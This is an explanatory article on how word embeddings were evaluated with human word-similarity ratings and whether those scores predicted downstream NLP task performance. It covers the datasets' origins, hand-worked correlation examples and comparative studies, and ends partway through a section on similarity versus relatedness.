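# When Cheap Tests Stop Measuring What They Stand For: The Case of Word-Embedding Evaluation

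## What does a word-similarity test measure, and why did it become standard?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text (a corpus). During the 2010s, embeddings became standard in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Systems for translating, parsing sentences and answering questions took them as input. Researchers had many competing methods for making embeddings and needed a way to tell which produced better vectors.

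Researchers usually evaluated word embeddings with a short test. People had rated a few hundred pairs of words for how alike they are, and a researcher checked whether the vectors put the pairs in roughly the same order. The score was a proxy, a quantity that one measures because it is easier to measure than the one that matters. For most users what mattered, the target, was how well a translation system or a text classifier would work with the vectors inside it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on quick scores in much the same way. Embeddings make a good case to study because the proxy can be calculated by hand, and because researchers eventually compared the scores with performance on tasks.

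### How a program learns a vector for a word

Embedding methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word occurs are evidence of what it means. NLP researchers usually trace it to a 1954 paper by the linguist Zellig Harris. A reader who first sees the word *rooibos* in "she poured two cups of hot rooibos" can guess that it is a drink. In *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*, McDonald and Ramscar controlled the contexts in which people in the laboratory encountered invented and barely familiar words, and found that these contexts changed people's similarity judgements about the words.

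The older way to turn the idea into numbers is to count how often words occur near each other. Each word gets a row with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and each entry records the count for that pair. Words that occur near the same words get similar rows. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018), in *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, put the length of these rows at hundreds of thousands of entries or even millions, so researchers commonly compress them. Newer methods train a small neural network that learns short vectors directly, often with 50 to 300 numbers per word.

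Skip-gram is the best known of these. Mikolov (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed it with three colleagues. The program starts by giving every word random numbers. It then moves through the corpus one word at a time, and at each word it tries to predict the words that stand within a few places on either side, a span that researchers call the context window. For a centre word *w*, it gives every possible neighbour *c* a probability:

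p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

Here v_w is the vector of *w* as a centre word, and u_c is a second vector that the program keeps for *c* as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. (In practice, programs replace that sum with something faster to compute.) When a real neighbour gets a low probability, the program adjusts the vectors to raise that probability. A related method, CBOW, instead predicts the centre word from its neighbours. Mikolov reported learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

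Training uses neither word meanings nor human similarity ratings. *Tea* and *coffee* end up with similar vectors because both are trained to predict *cup*, *hot* and *drink*, and two vectors most easily produce the same predictions when they point in the same direction. When the vectors agree with human ratings, this shows that word similarity can be learned from plain text, which is a large part of why the test looked so informative.

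### Testing the vectors alone, or inside a system

In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (2015), Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues divide evaluations of embeddings into two kinds. An intrinsic evaluation tests the vectors themselves, without using them in a task. The standard example is comparing them with human similarity ratings. An extrinsic, or downstream, evaluation feeds the vectors into a larger system and measures how well that system performs its task.

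Four downstream tasks recur in this literature, and *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) describes them all. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Chunking marks the beginning and end of short phrases, such as the noun phrase "the old bridge". Named-entity recognition finds names and labels them as people, organisations or other types. Sentiment classification labels a piece of text, often a film review, as favourable or unfavourable.

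A downstream evaluation takes some work. For sentiment classification, Schnabel and colleagues took 50,000 film reviews that were already labeled, combined the word vectors in each review into a single vector, and trained a classifier on the results. They trained and tested it ten times, on different divisions of the reviews, and repeated this process for each of six embedding methods. The final score depends on the classifier as well as the embedding, so a researcher who wants to evaluate only the vectors has another reason to prefer a direct test.

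### Scoring five pairs by hand

WordSim-353, for years the most popular similarity dataset, has 353 pairs of English words, each with an average human similarity score from 0 to 10. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) lists five of them: *money–cash* (9.15), *love–sex* (6.77), *lad–brother* (4.46), *development–issue* (3.97) and *stock–jaguar* (0.92).

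The first step is to get the model's own opinion of each pair, so to speak, from its vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product from before, and ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real word vectors have far more entries, but the calculation is the same. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the cosine doesn't change. It depends only on the vectors' directions, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

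The second step is to rank the pairs twice, once by human score and once by cosine. The human scores below are real, but the cosines are invented for the example.

| Word pair | Human score | Human rank | Invented cosine | Model rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money–cash | 9.15 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| love–sex | 6.77 | 2 | 0.39 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| lad–brother | 4.46 | 3 | 0.52 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
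| development–issue | 3.97 | 4 | 0.44 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| stock–jaguar | 0.92 | 5 | 0.11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last step boils the two rankings down to one number, Spearman's ρ (the Greek letter rho), a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. With *n* pairs and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 6 and *n* is 5, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The imaginary model's ranking matches the human ranking at the top and bottom of the list but differs in the middle.

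Because ρ uses only ranks, it ignores how far apart the cosines are. Suppose a second model gave the five pairs cosines of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, in the human order. It would score a perfect 1, although its cosine for *stock–jaguar* would be nearly as high as its cosine for *money–cash*. With so few pairs, a small change in one cosine can also change the score a lot. Raising the first model's cosine for *love–sex* from 0.39 to 0.45 moves that pair up one place and lifts ρ from 0.7 to 0.9. On the full 353 pairs, swapping two neighbours in the model's ranking changes ρ by less than 0.0001, so it takes many changes of order to produce a visible difference.

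Schnabel and colleagues, using vectors of 50 numbers, got a correlation of 0.64 on WordSim-353 with CBOW. They got 0.195 with random projection, a crude method that compresses word counts at random.

The test measures how closely a model's ranking of a particular list of word pairs agrees with the average person's ranking of the same list. Some of the comparisons are odd. A rater who gives *lad–brother* a 4 and *development–issue* a 5 is not obviously wrong, and few people would ever have reason to compare the two pairs. Schnabel and colleagues similarly point out that a full ranking has to settle whether *dog* and *cat* are more alike than *banana* and *apple*. Models are scored as if such judgments were facts about English.

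### Where the word pairs came from

Rubenstein and Goodenough made the first of these lists in 1965 to test the distributional hypothesis, not to grade software. The test required an independent measure of how alike words are in meaning. Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims (2013), in *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures*, report that each rater received 65 slips of paper with a pair of nouns on each, read through them all, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then scored every pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (strongly synonymous).

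Rubenstein and Goodenough found that words closer in meaning shared more of their contexts, but the shape of the relationship showed that context reliably identified only pairs that are *very* similar in meaning. The later use of their data fits poorly with this finding, since a model's ρ over the whole list also depends on how well it orders the middling and dissimilar pairs, for which they had found context a poor guide.

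Miller and Charles (1991), in *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity*, tested the same theory. They reused 30 of the 65 pairs, ten from each of the high, middle and low parts of the scale, and compared the ratings with how well people could tell the two nouns' sentence contexts apart. The more alike two nouns were in meaning, the harder their contexts were to distinguish. The ratings were also very stable, so the later problems with similarity tests did not arise because people answer at random. Szumlanski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the 1991 scores and the 1965 ones, and later repeats with the same 30 pairs gave 0.96 and 0.95.

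WordSim-353 came out of research on web search. In *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, Gabrilovich (2002) offers the data for training or testing programs that estimate word similarity. He asks users to cite *Placing Search in Context*, which he wrote with six colleagues. Thirteen people scored 153 of the word pairs, and sixteen scored the other 200. The set includes all 30 of Miller and Charles's pairs, with new ratings.

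The instructions for WordSim-353 confused similarity with relatedness. Similar words name like things (*car*, *train*), while related words merely go together (*cup*, *coffee*). Raters were asked for a "numerical similarity score", but 10 stood for "words VERY closely related", and they were told to treat opposites as similar (quoted in Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2015, *SimLex-999*). The raters agreed only moderately, with an average ρ of 0.61 between two raters, according to Hill and colleagues.

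The MEN dataset came from work that combined text with images. Bruni, Tran and Baroni built its 3,000 word pairs from the labels in a collection of pictures. They asked raters to pick the more related of two pairs instead of scoring each pair on a numerical scale, reasoning that people find choosing more natural than scoring. Each pair went through 50 comparisons, and its score is the number it won. The instructions asked only which pair was more "related", and the examples included both *car–automobile* and *wheels–car*.

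Rare Word had an entirely different purpose, which was to test a particular method. In *Better Word Representations with Recursive Neural Networks for Morphology*, Luong, Socher and Manning (2013) presented a method that builds the vector of a complex word such as *unfortunately* from its parts. Existing lists held too few complex words to show whether it worked, so they made their own. They chose uncommon words by frequency and by prefix or suffix, used the lexical database WordNet to find each one a partner, and paid people online to rate pairs such as *untracked–inaccessible* and *apocalyptical–prophetic* from 0 to 10. Raters could say that they did not know a word, and 2,034 of the 3,145 pairs were kept.

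Luong and colleagues' results also show that the choice of word list can change which set of vectors scores higher. One public set, from Huang and colleagues, scored 0.63 on WordSim-353 and 0.02 on Rare Word, while another, from Collobert and colleagues, scored 0.50 and 0.27.

SimLex-999 was the most carefully made of these tests. Hill and colleagues recruited 500 people and used synonyms to explain how similarity differs from association. Each person rated word pairs with sliders on a scale from 0 to 6 (the published scores run from 0 to 10) and had to pass check questions. Most of the pairs came from an older experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so the list has many strongly associated words, often with quite different meanings. It has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs.

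| Dataset | Year | Pairs | Judgements per pair | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein–Goodenough (RG-65) | 1965 | 65 | 51 | Sorted slips, then scored similarity of meaning, 0–4 |
| Miller–Charles (MC-30) | 1991 | 30 | 38 | Scored similarity of meaning, 0–4 |
| WordSim-353 | 2002 | 353 | 13 or 16 | Gave a "similarity" score, 0–10, with 10 for closely related words |
| MEN | 2012 | 3,000 | 50 | Chose the more related of two pairs |
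| Rare Word | 2013 | 2,034 | 10 | Scored similarity, 0–10 |
| SimLex-999 | 2015 | 999 | about 50 | Scored similarity as opposed to association, 0–6 |

The figure of 51 raters for the 1965 study is from Luong and colleagues. Hill and colleagues give 15.

Over these fifty years, the purpose of the ratings changed. Rubenstein and Goodenough used them to test whether context tracks meaning. Embedding researchers treated that as settled and used the ratings to compare how much meaning different vectors had captured. Schnabel and colleagues complain that most of the lists were "collected opportunistically" from psycholinguistics, information retrieval and image analysis, and so were never designed to evaluate embeddings.

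### Why the test spread

By 2014 running the test took almost no effort. *Community Evaluation and Exchange of Word Vectors at wordvectors.org* (Faruqui and Dyer, 2014) presented a website where anyone could upload a file of vectors and get back a Spearman's ρ on each of ten similarity datasets. Researchers who submitted their full vocabulary got a place on a leaderboard. Faruqui also released a script for researchers to run on their own machines, which scores a file of vectors on a whole folder of datasets with one command. The wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, had a public league table for WordSim-353 alone, *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*, which lists algorithms in order of their ρ.

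Half of the ten datasets shared word pairs with one another, so together they gave less evidence than ten separate tests would have. Two were subsets of WordSim-353, and the 30 Miller–Charles pairs came from the Rubenstein–Goodenough list and also appear in WordSim-353. A model that happened to do well on the shared pairs would be rewarded for them several times. Faruqui and Dyer also planned for the site to go beyond similarity, and their plan for testing submitted vectors included a sentiment classifier and a sentence-completion task.

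People used word-similarity tests because they were quick and convenient. Scoring a model on WordSim-353 means looking up some vectors, calculating 353 cosines and sorting them, which a laptop does in seconds. There is no classifier to train and no labelled text to buy. A researcher can quickly score fifty settings of a new method, and Faruqui and colleagues count this faster prototyping among the test's attractions. The result is a single number that fits in a table beside those from other papers. Downstream tasks were harder to compare because, as Faruqui and colleagues note, the field had no standard set of them. Two papers that each reported an improvement in tagging might have used different taggers and different text.

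Analogy questions, the other popular intrinsic test, had the same appeal. To complete "England is to London as France is to …", a program takes the vector for *London*, subtracts *England*, adds *France* and looks for the nearest word. Faruqui and colleagues cite a proof by Levy and Goldberg that this amounts to adding and subtracting word similarities, so analogy questions were less independent of word-similarity tests than they seemed.

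Researchers also had a serious argument for similarity scores besides convenience. People who release embeddings often don't know what others will use them for, so they can't run a downstream evaluation. Hill and colleagues argue that judging similarity is a complex operation that can draw on rich knowledge of concepts, and that it therefore makes "an effective proxy evaluation" for general-purpose models. Similarity might also help directly in a downstream task. A sentiment classifier trained on reviews that contain *superb* but not *magnificent* can still handle *magnificent* if the two words' vectors are close together.

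All of this assumes that, of two sets of vectors, the one with the higher ρ will do better in a task. This rests on a larger assumption that embeddings fall on a single scale of quality, so that better vectors are better for everything. The *superb* example makes this plausible for sentiment, but it is much less obvious for part-of-speech tagging. Faruqui and colleagues point out that a tagger may benefit from treating *cat* and *man* as alike, since both are nouns, but vectors that do this would score lower on a similarity test.

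Some people who ran the test did not need to assume that its scores predict performance on downstream tasks. Bakarov separates engineers, who want embeddings for tasks, from computational linguists, who use them to study meaning. For a linguist who wants to know how much of human judgement can be recovered from text, agreement with the ratings is close to the target itself. An engineer who uses the same correlation, ρ, to choose vectors for a tagger is using it as a proxy. Schnabel and colleagues ran downstream tasks alongside the similarity tests and found that different tasks favoured different embeddings.

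## Did word-similarity scores predict performance on real tasks?

To check whether similarity scores predict task performance, researchers can score several sets of word vectors on a similarity list and on a task, then correlate the two sets of scores. This measures what psychologists call criterion validity, the degree to which a test score predicts an independently measured outcome. Several groups ran this comparison between 2015 and 2020, and their correlations range from −0.98 to 1.00. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks each group chose and what made its embeddings differ from one another.

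### Six methods and two tasks

Schnabel and colleagues compared six ways of making embeddings, each producing 50 numbers per word and trained on nearly the same Wikipedia text. Besides CBOW and random projection, they used GloVe, TSCCA and Hellinger PCA (H-PCA), which all compress counts of which words occur together, and C&W, an early neural method. The tasks were noun-phrase chunking and classifying film reviews by sentiment. Both tasks use F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

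| Method | WordSim-353 (correlation) | Chunking (F1) | Sentiment (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 0.640 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 0.548 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 0.544 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 0.498 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| H-PCA | 0.329 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 0.195 | 93.90 | 62.95 |
| No embedding | – | 93.78 | 88.90 |

Across the six methods, the rank correlation between WordSim-353 and chunking is about 0.06. CBOW and random projection have the largest gap on WordSim-353 but differ by only 0.03 points on chunking, and the best chunker used C&W, which ranked fourth on similarity. The rank correlation between WordSim-353 and sentiment is 0.94, because only GloVe and TSCCA swap places.

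The chunking result is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. The chunker scored 93.78 without any embedding, and the best vectors added only a third of a point, so no test of the vectors could predict much. Still, C&W beat every method except TSCCA by a statistically significant margin, so the differences weren't pure noise.

The sentiment classifier had only the vectors to work with, so they mattered a great deal, and its scores spread over almost 13 points. But a classifier that simply counted the words in each review scored 88.90, 13 points better than CBOW. Anyone who used WordSim-353 to choose an embedding for this task would have picked the best of the six, but would still have done worse than by counting words.

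Schnabel and colleagues also checked the similarity scores against people's direct preferences. They took 100 words, found each word's nearest, 5th-nearest and 50th-nearest neighbours in every embedding, and asked people online which neighbour was most similar to the original word. For *skillfully*, the options were *expertly* (from CBOW, GloVe and TSCCA), *cleverly* (random projection), *swiftly* (C&W) and *pointedly* (H-PCA). People chose CBOW's neighbours most often and random projection's least often, and both the order of the methods and the gaps between them matched the similarity scores.

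So WordSim-353 was a good substitute for asking people about similarity, though the agreement is a little less surprising because the raters got nearly the same instructions as the original WordSim-353 raters. It was less good a substitute for another exercise, in which raters saw a word with its two nearest neighbours and an intruder, such as *finally*, *eventually*, *immediately* and *put*, and had to spot the intruder. TSCCA did best at this, although its lead over CBOW and GloVe was not significant. The similarity scores measure what people call similarity quite well, so if they fail to predict performance on a task, the task probably needs something else.

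### One method and nine context windows

The study that people most often cite against the test is *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (2016). In it, Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo trained nine skip-gram embeddings on the same 3.8 billion words of English, varying only the context window, from 1 word on each side to 30.

Chiu and colleagues used three sequence-labelling tasks, in which a system labels every word in a sentence: part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition. Their system was a small neural network whose only input was the vectors and capitalisation of five words at a time. Developers often let a network adjust the vectors as it learns a task, but Chiu and colleagues kept the vectors fixed to bring out their differences. The gaps below are therefore probably wider than they would be in a system built for the best possible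 score.

| | Window 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 (ρ) | 0.621 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| MEN (ρ) | 0.671 | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| MTurk-771 (ρ) | 0.589 | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| SimLex-999 (ρ) | 0.344 | 0.330 | 0.318 | 0.291 | 0.281 | 0.271 |
| Chunking (F-score) | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.860 |
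| Named entities (F-score) | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy) | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

As the window grows from 1 to 30, the WordSim-353 score rises from 0.62 to 0.70 and the chunking score falls from 0.914 to 0.860, or 5.4 points on the hundred-point scale. All three tasks went best with a window of 1 and worst with a window of 30. Chiu and colleagues then ranked the nine embeddings on every measure and calculated ρ between each similarity list and each task:

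| Similarity list | Chunking | Named entities | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| Rare Word | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| YP-130 | −0.82 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| MC-30 | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.90 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

Six of the eight lists correlate negatively with all three tasks. Chiu and colleagues conclude that, when choosing among these embeddings, "it is better to make a choice at random" than to follow any of those six. For example, the embedding ranked highest by WordSim-353, with a window of 25, scores 0.869 on chunking, while a random pick would average 0.891 and the best embedding scores 0.914. The selection loss, which is the difference between the best available embedding and the one ranked highest by the proxy, is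 4.5 points here. For SimLex-999 it is zero on all three tasks.

The paper contains a few errors. Its discussion lists MTurk-287 as the other list with a positive correlation, but the table and the scores show that it is MTurk-771. With only nine embeddings, correlations of about 0.3 are too small to rely on. The Rare Word row also duplicates the MTurk-287 row. Recalculating the Rare Word correlations from the published scores gives −0.42, −0.19 and −0.40, and the same calculation gives −0.88 for YP-130 and tagging instead of −0.50. These corrections don't change the sign of any correlation.

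A bigger worry is that the correlation of −0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine embeddings differ only in window size. As the window widens, MEN scores rise at nearly every step and chunking scores fall at every step, and any two quantities that behave like this will have a ρ close to −1. The experiment shows that one setting moves the test and task scores in opposite directions, which is much less than nine independent pieces of evidence. The same problem applies to SimLex-999's perfect 1.00, since its score also falls as the window widens. Chiu and colleagues' explanation is that narrow windows capture a word's grammatical role and wide ones its topic.

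Still, everyone who trains skip-gram vectors has to choose a window size, and a researcher who used WordSim-353 or MEN to choose one for a tagger would have picked a size that made the tagger perform worse.

### Tasks about what a text means

The results look quite different when the task is to classify whole texts. In *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) compared 21 sets of vectors on three tasks of this kind or close to it. The tasks were to tell which of two related newsgroups a message came from (for example, baseball or hockey), to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and to decide whether an adjective and noun form a metaphor. The figures are Pearson correlations, which also run from −1 to 1 but use the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

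| Task | MEN | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topic | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Metaphor | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

MEN had the most negative correlation with chunking in Chiu and colleagues' experiment, but here it is the best predictor on every task. This makes sense because MEN's raters judged relatedness. Similar vectors for *pitcher* and *inning* help in telling baseball from hockey, although a pitcher isn't like an inning. SimLex-999 penalises vectors for this kind of similarity. SimLex-999's near-perfect record was therefore specific to one comparison, and researchers can't treat it as the one good list among bad ones.

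The correlations are moderate, and they come from fewer than 21 independent cases. The 21 sets represent only 11 methods, because Tsvetkov and colleagues trained five of the methods three times each to allow for random variation. However, they wrote the paper to promote a rival quick test called QVEC, so they had no reason to exaggerate how well word similarity predicts performance.

Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues (2016), in *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings*, found a similar difference between tasks within a single set of embeddings. A multilingual embedding places the words of several languages in one space, so that English *dog* should end up near Italian *cane*. They trained 17 of these for English, Italian and Danish and scored them on pairs of one English and one Italian word. The similarity score had a correlation of 0.386 with performance at sorting news stories by topic, but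 only 0.007 with performance at dependency parsing, which means working out which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on.

Both correlations come from the same 17 embeddings, so the choice of embeddings can't explain the gap between them. But the topic result is shaky, because a correlation across 17 cases must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and at least 12 of the embeddings were variants of one method. Ammar and colleagues describe the similarity test as a poor predictor of both tasks. Their other traditional test, which checked whether a word's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation, did worse, with correlations of 0.066 for topics and −0.292 for parsing.

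### The reply: sixty models and eight tasks

Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) gave the main reply to Chiu and colleagues in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*. They objected that the negative results were based on very few embeddings (nine in Chiu and colleagues' study, five in another) and on the same few sequence-labelling tasks.

Their own comparison had 60 embeddings, all trained on English Wikipedia. They used every combination of three methods (skip-gram, CBOW and GloVe), four definitions of context and five vector sizes from 25 to 500 dimensions. They trained some embeddings on the two words on either side of the centre word, and others on words grammatically linked to it. Half of the embeddings also recorded each context word's position or grammatical role.

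They kept the three sequence-labelling tasks and added five others:

- naming the relation between two nouns in a sentence
- telling opinion from factual description
- judging the sentiment of single sentences
- judging the sentiment of whole reviews
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither

Rogers and colleagues confirmed that none of the similarity or analogy tests correlated well with any of the three sequence-labelling tasks. However, the similarity scores did correlate with all five of the added tasks. They conclude that the traditional tests are "after all useful for predicting performance on some downstream tasks".

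The similarity lists also produced very similar rankings of the embeddings, including MEN and SimLex-999, whose rankings had been nearly opposite in Chiu and colleagues' experiment. The ordinary context window was two words throughout, so the setting that had made those two lists disagree did not vary.

To find out why the tasks divide like this, Rogers and colleagues looked at which words are close together in each embedding. They took 908 English words and looked up the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each in every embedding, which makes 908,000 word pairs per embedding. A program then used dictionaries and text statistics to label the pairs for 21 features, such as whether the two words were synonyms or opposites, whether they had the same part of speech, and whether the neighbour was rare.

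Embeddings that placed many synonyms, opposites and other dictionary-related words near each other did well on the similarity tests and the five added tasks. Embeddings that grouped words by part of speech, grammatical form or derivation did better on sequence labelling. An embedding with more neighbours of one kind tends to have fewer of the other. Similarity tests reward synonyms, so it makes sense that their scores would be poor predictors of performance on sequence labelling.

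This explanation has its limits. GloVe had a larger share of same-part-of-speech neighbours than skip-gram and did much worse at tagging and chunking. Rogers and colleagues take this to mean that such information is necessary for a good tagger but not sufficient. They print task scores for three of the 60 embeddings, one per method, each with 500 numbers per word and an ordinary context:

| Task | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | Best minus worst |
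|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 78.23 | 77.53 | 66.10 | 12.13 |
| Named entities | 75.72 | 75.21 | 69.62 | 6.10 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 87.86 | 87.66 | 83.80 | 4.06 |
| Relation between nouns | 74.80 | 74.78 | 71.05 | 3.75 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 76.86 | 75.90 | 74.60 | 2.26 |
| Opinion or description | 89.92 | 89.80 | 89.16 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 82.73 | 82.22 | 82.24 | 0.51 |
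| Does one sentence follow? | 69.74 | 69.29 | 69.51 | 0.45 |

The choice of embedding matters most for the three tasks that similarity scores fail to predict. For three of the five tasks they do predict, even the worst embedding here scores less than a point below the best, and a good correlation is of little use when the options perform about equally well. Scores for the other 57 embeddings may well have varied more, since some had only 25 numbers per word.

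Vector size may also account for some of the agreement. If an embedding with 25 numbers per word does worse than one with 500 both on WordSim-353 and at judging reviews, that alone produces a positive correlation, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two embeddings of the same size. Calculating the correlation separately for each size would show how much of the agreement remains. Rogers and colleagues' result is still the best evidence for the test, because they compared far more embeddings than earlier researchers did and varied them in several ways at once.

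### How much depends on which models go in

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models*, criticised Chiu and colleagues for a different reason. They argue that in practice people rarely compare embeddings that differ only in their window, so the conclusion might be biased. They assembled 16 embeddings. Six were made with different methods on the same text, two were ready-made ones from the web, and the other eight were copies of these with a statistical adjustment called variance normalisation. They used 13 similarity lists, and for sequence labelling they reused Chiu and colleagues' network.

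As in the earlier results, they found that no quick test correlated highly with performance on tagging, chunking or named-entity recognition. Word similarity correlated better with English–French translation, and analogy questions correlated best with sentiment analysis.

However, the scores Wang and colleagues report for the six embeddings trained on the same text don't fit that pattern. The table lists those scores, and its last row gives ρ between WordSim-353 and each task, calculated from them. The two review columns use the same film reviews but different neural networks, an LSTM, which reads a text in order, and a CNN, which looks for short patterns anywhere in it. Translation quality is measured in perplexity, where lower is better, and ρ takes this into account.

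| Method | WordSim-353 | Chunking | Translation | Reviews (LSTM) | Reviews (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ngram2vec | 0.742 | 88.74 | 77.79 | 79.32 | 89.29 |
| Skip-gram | 0.716 | 88.21 | 79.14 | 85.36 | 88.78 |
| Dict2vec | 0.694 | 86.54 | 78.84 | 62.71 | 88.94 |
| FastText | 0.648 | 87.96 | 82.60 | 73.97 | 83.69 |
| CBOW | 0.643 | 84.91 | 102.33 | 86.93 | 85.88 |
| GloVe | 0.597 | 84.11 | 84.20 | 70.41 | 87.56 |
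| ρ with WordSim-353 | | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Among these six, WordSim-353 ranks the embeddings almost perfectly for chunking, and its ρ for named-entity recognition is 0.89. The low correlations that Wang and colleagues report for all 16 must therefore come from including the two downloads and the eight adjusted copies. Six embeddings are too few to conclude that the test works for chunking. Schnabel and colleagues also had six methods and one of the same kinds of task, and their figures gave a correlation of 0.06. The two sets of six show how easily the result changes with the choice of embeddings.

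The review columns also don't support a simple rule about tasks. With the same reviews and vectors, changing the network moves ρ from 0.14 to 0.71. Dict2vec comes last with the LSTM and second with the CNN. This is probably because a network learns which of a vector's entries to use, and different networks use them differently, whereas cosine similarity always combines all the entries in the same way. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) similarly reports that the cosine similarity between different versions of a whole sentence's vector did not predict how the versions would compare on linguistic tasks.

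### Bad embeddings and merely different ones

In *On the Correlation of Word Embedding Evaluation Metrics*, Torregrossa, Claveau and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to reconcile the results. They argue that different methods capture different aspects of language, so Schnabel and colleagues were unlikely to find a correlation across methods, but that quick-test scores should correlate with task performance among embeddings from the same method. As support, they cite *Revisiting correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations of word embeddings*, in which Qiu, Li and colleagues studied Chinese embeddings and, by Torregrossa and colleagues' account, found significant correlations.

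The rule can't be right as it stands. Chiu and colleagues found the most negative correlations of any study using nine embeddings that all came from skip-gram, while Wang and colleagues tested six different methods and found some of the most positive correlations.

Torregrossa and colleagues made 140 embeddings with FastText, drawing the settings at random. Vector size ranged from 20 to 150, and the number of passes through the text from one to five. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the vectors, varied by a factor of a hundred. Some embeddings were trained on all of Wikipedia and others on a tenth of it. A few combinations of settings will produce vectors that have barely learned anything. Those vectors will do badly on WordSim-353 and on almost every task, which makes the correlation positive. Torregrossa and colleagues present such correlations as a fast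 way to pick the best embedding out of many, but the design of their experiment suggests a better rule, which is to use word-similarity scores to rule out badly trained embeddings.

None of Chiu and colleagues' nine embeddings was a failure of this kind. They trained all nine on the same 3.8 billion words, changing only the window size, and the embeddings differed more in the kind of information they captured than in the amount. In such a comparison, a similarity test favours the embedding that captures more of what the raters had in mind, and whether this helps depends on the task.

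The evidence supports using word-similarity scores to rule out bad embeddings. Random projection came last on WordSim-353 and on both of Schnabel and colleagues' tasks. Using the scores to choose between competent embeddings is reasonable if the task depends on the meaning of whole texts, although the gain may be small. For sequence labelling, the correlations between similarity scores and task performance range from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a researcher can't know in advance which to expect for the embeddings she is comparing.

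A better word list would not make similarity scores predict performance on every task. Rogers and colleagues found that sequence-labelling scores were only weakly correlated with scores on tasks about meaning, which contradicts the assumption that embeddings fall on a single scale of quality. The weak correlation also limits how well any single score can predict both. If two tasks' scores are uncorrelated, the squares of a test's Pearson correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. A test that correlated at 0.9 with sentiment scores could then correlate at no more than 0.44 with tagging scores.

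## What besides meaning moved the scores?

A similarity score can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how well the vectors capture meaning. Some come from the word lists and the people who rated them, and others from the arithmetic that turns vectors into a score.

### Similar words and related words

Faruqui and colleagues point out that WordSim-353's raters rated *cup–coffee* higher than *car–train*. This was sensible, since the instructions didn't clearly distinguish similarity from relatedness, but it means vectors can lose points on WordSim-353 for getting similarity right.

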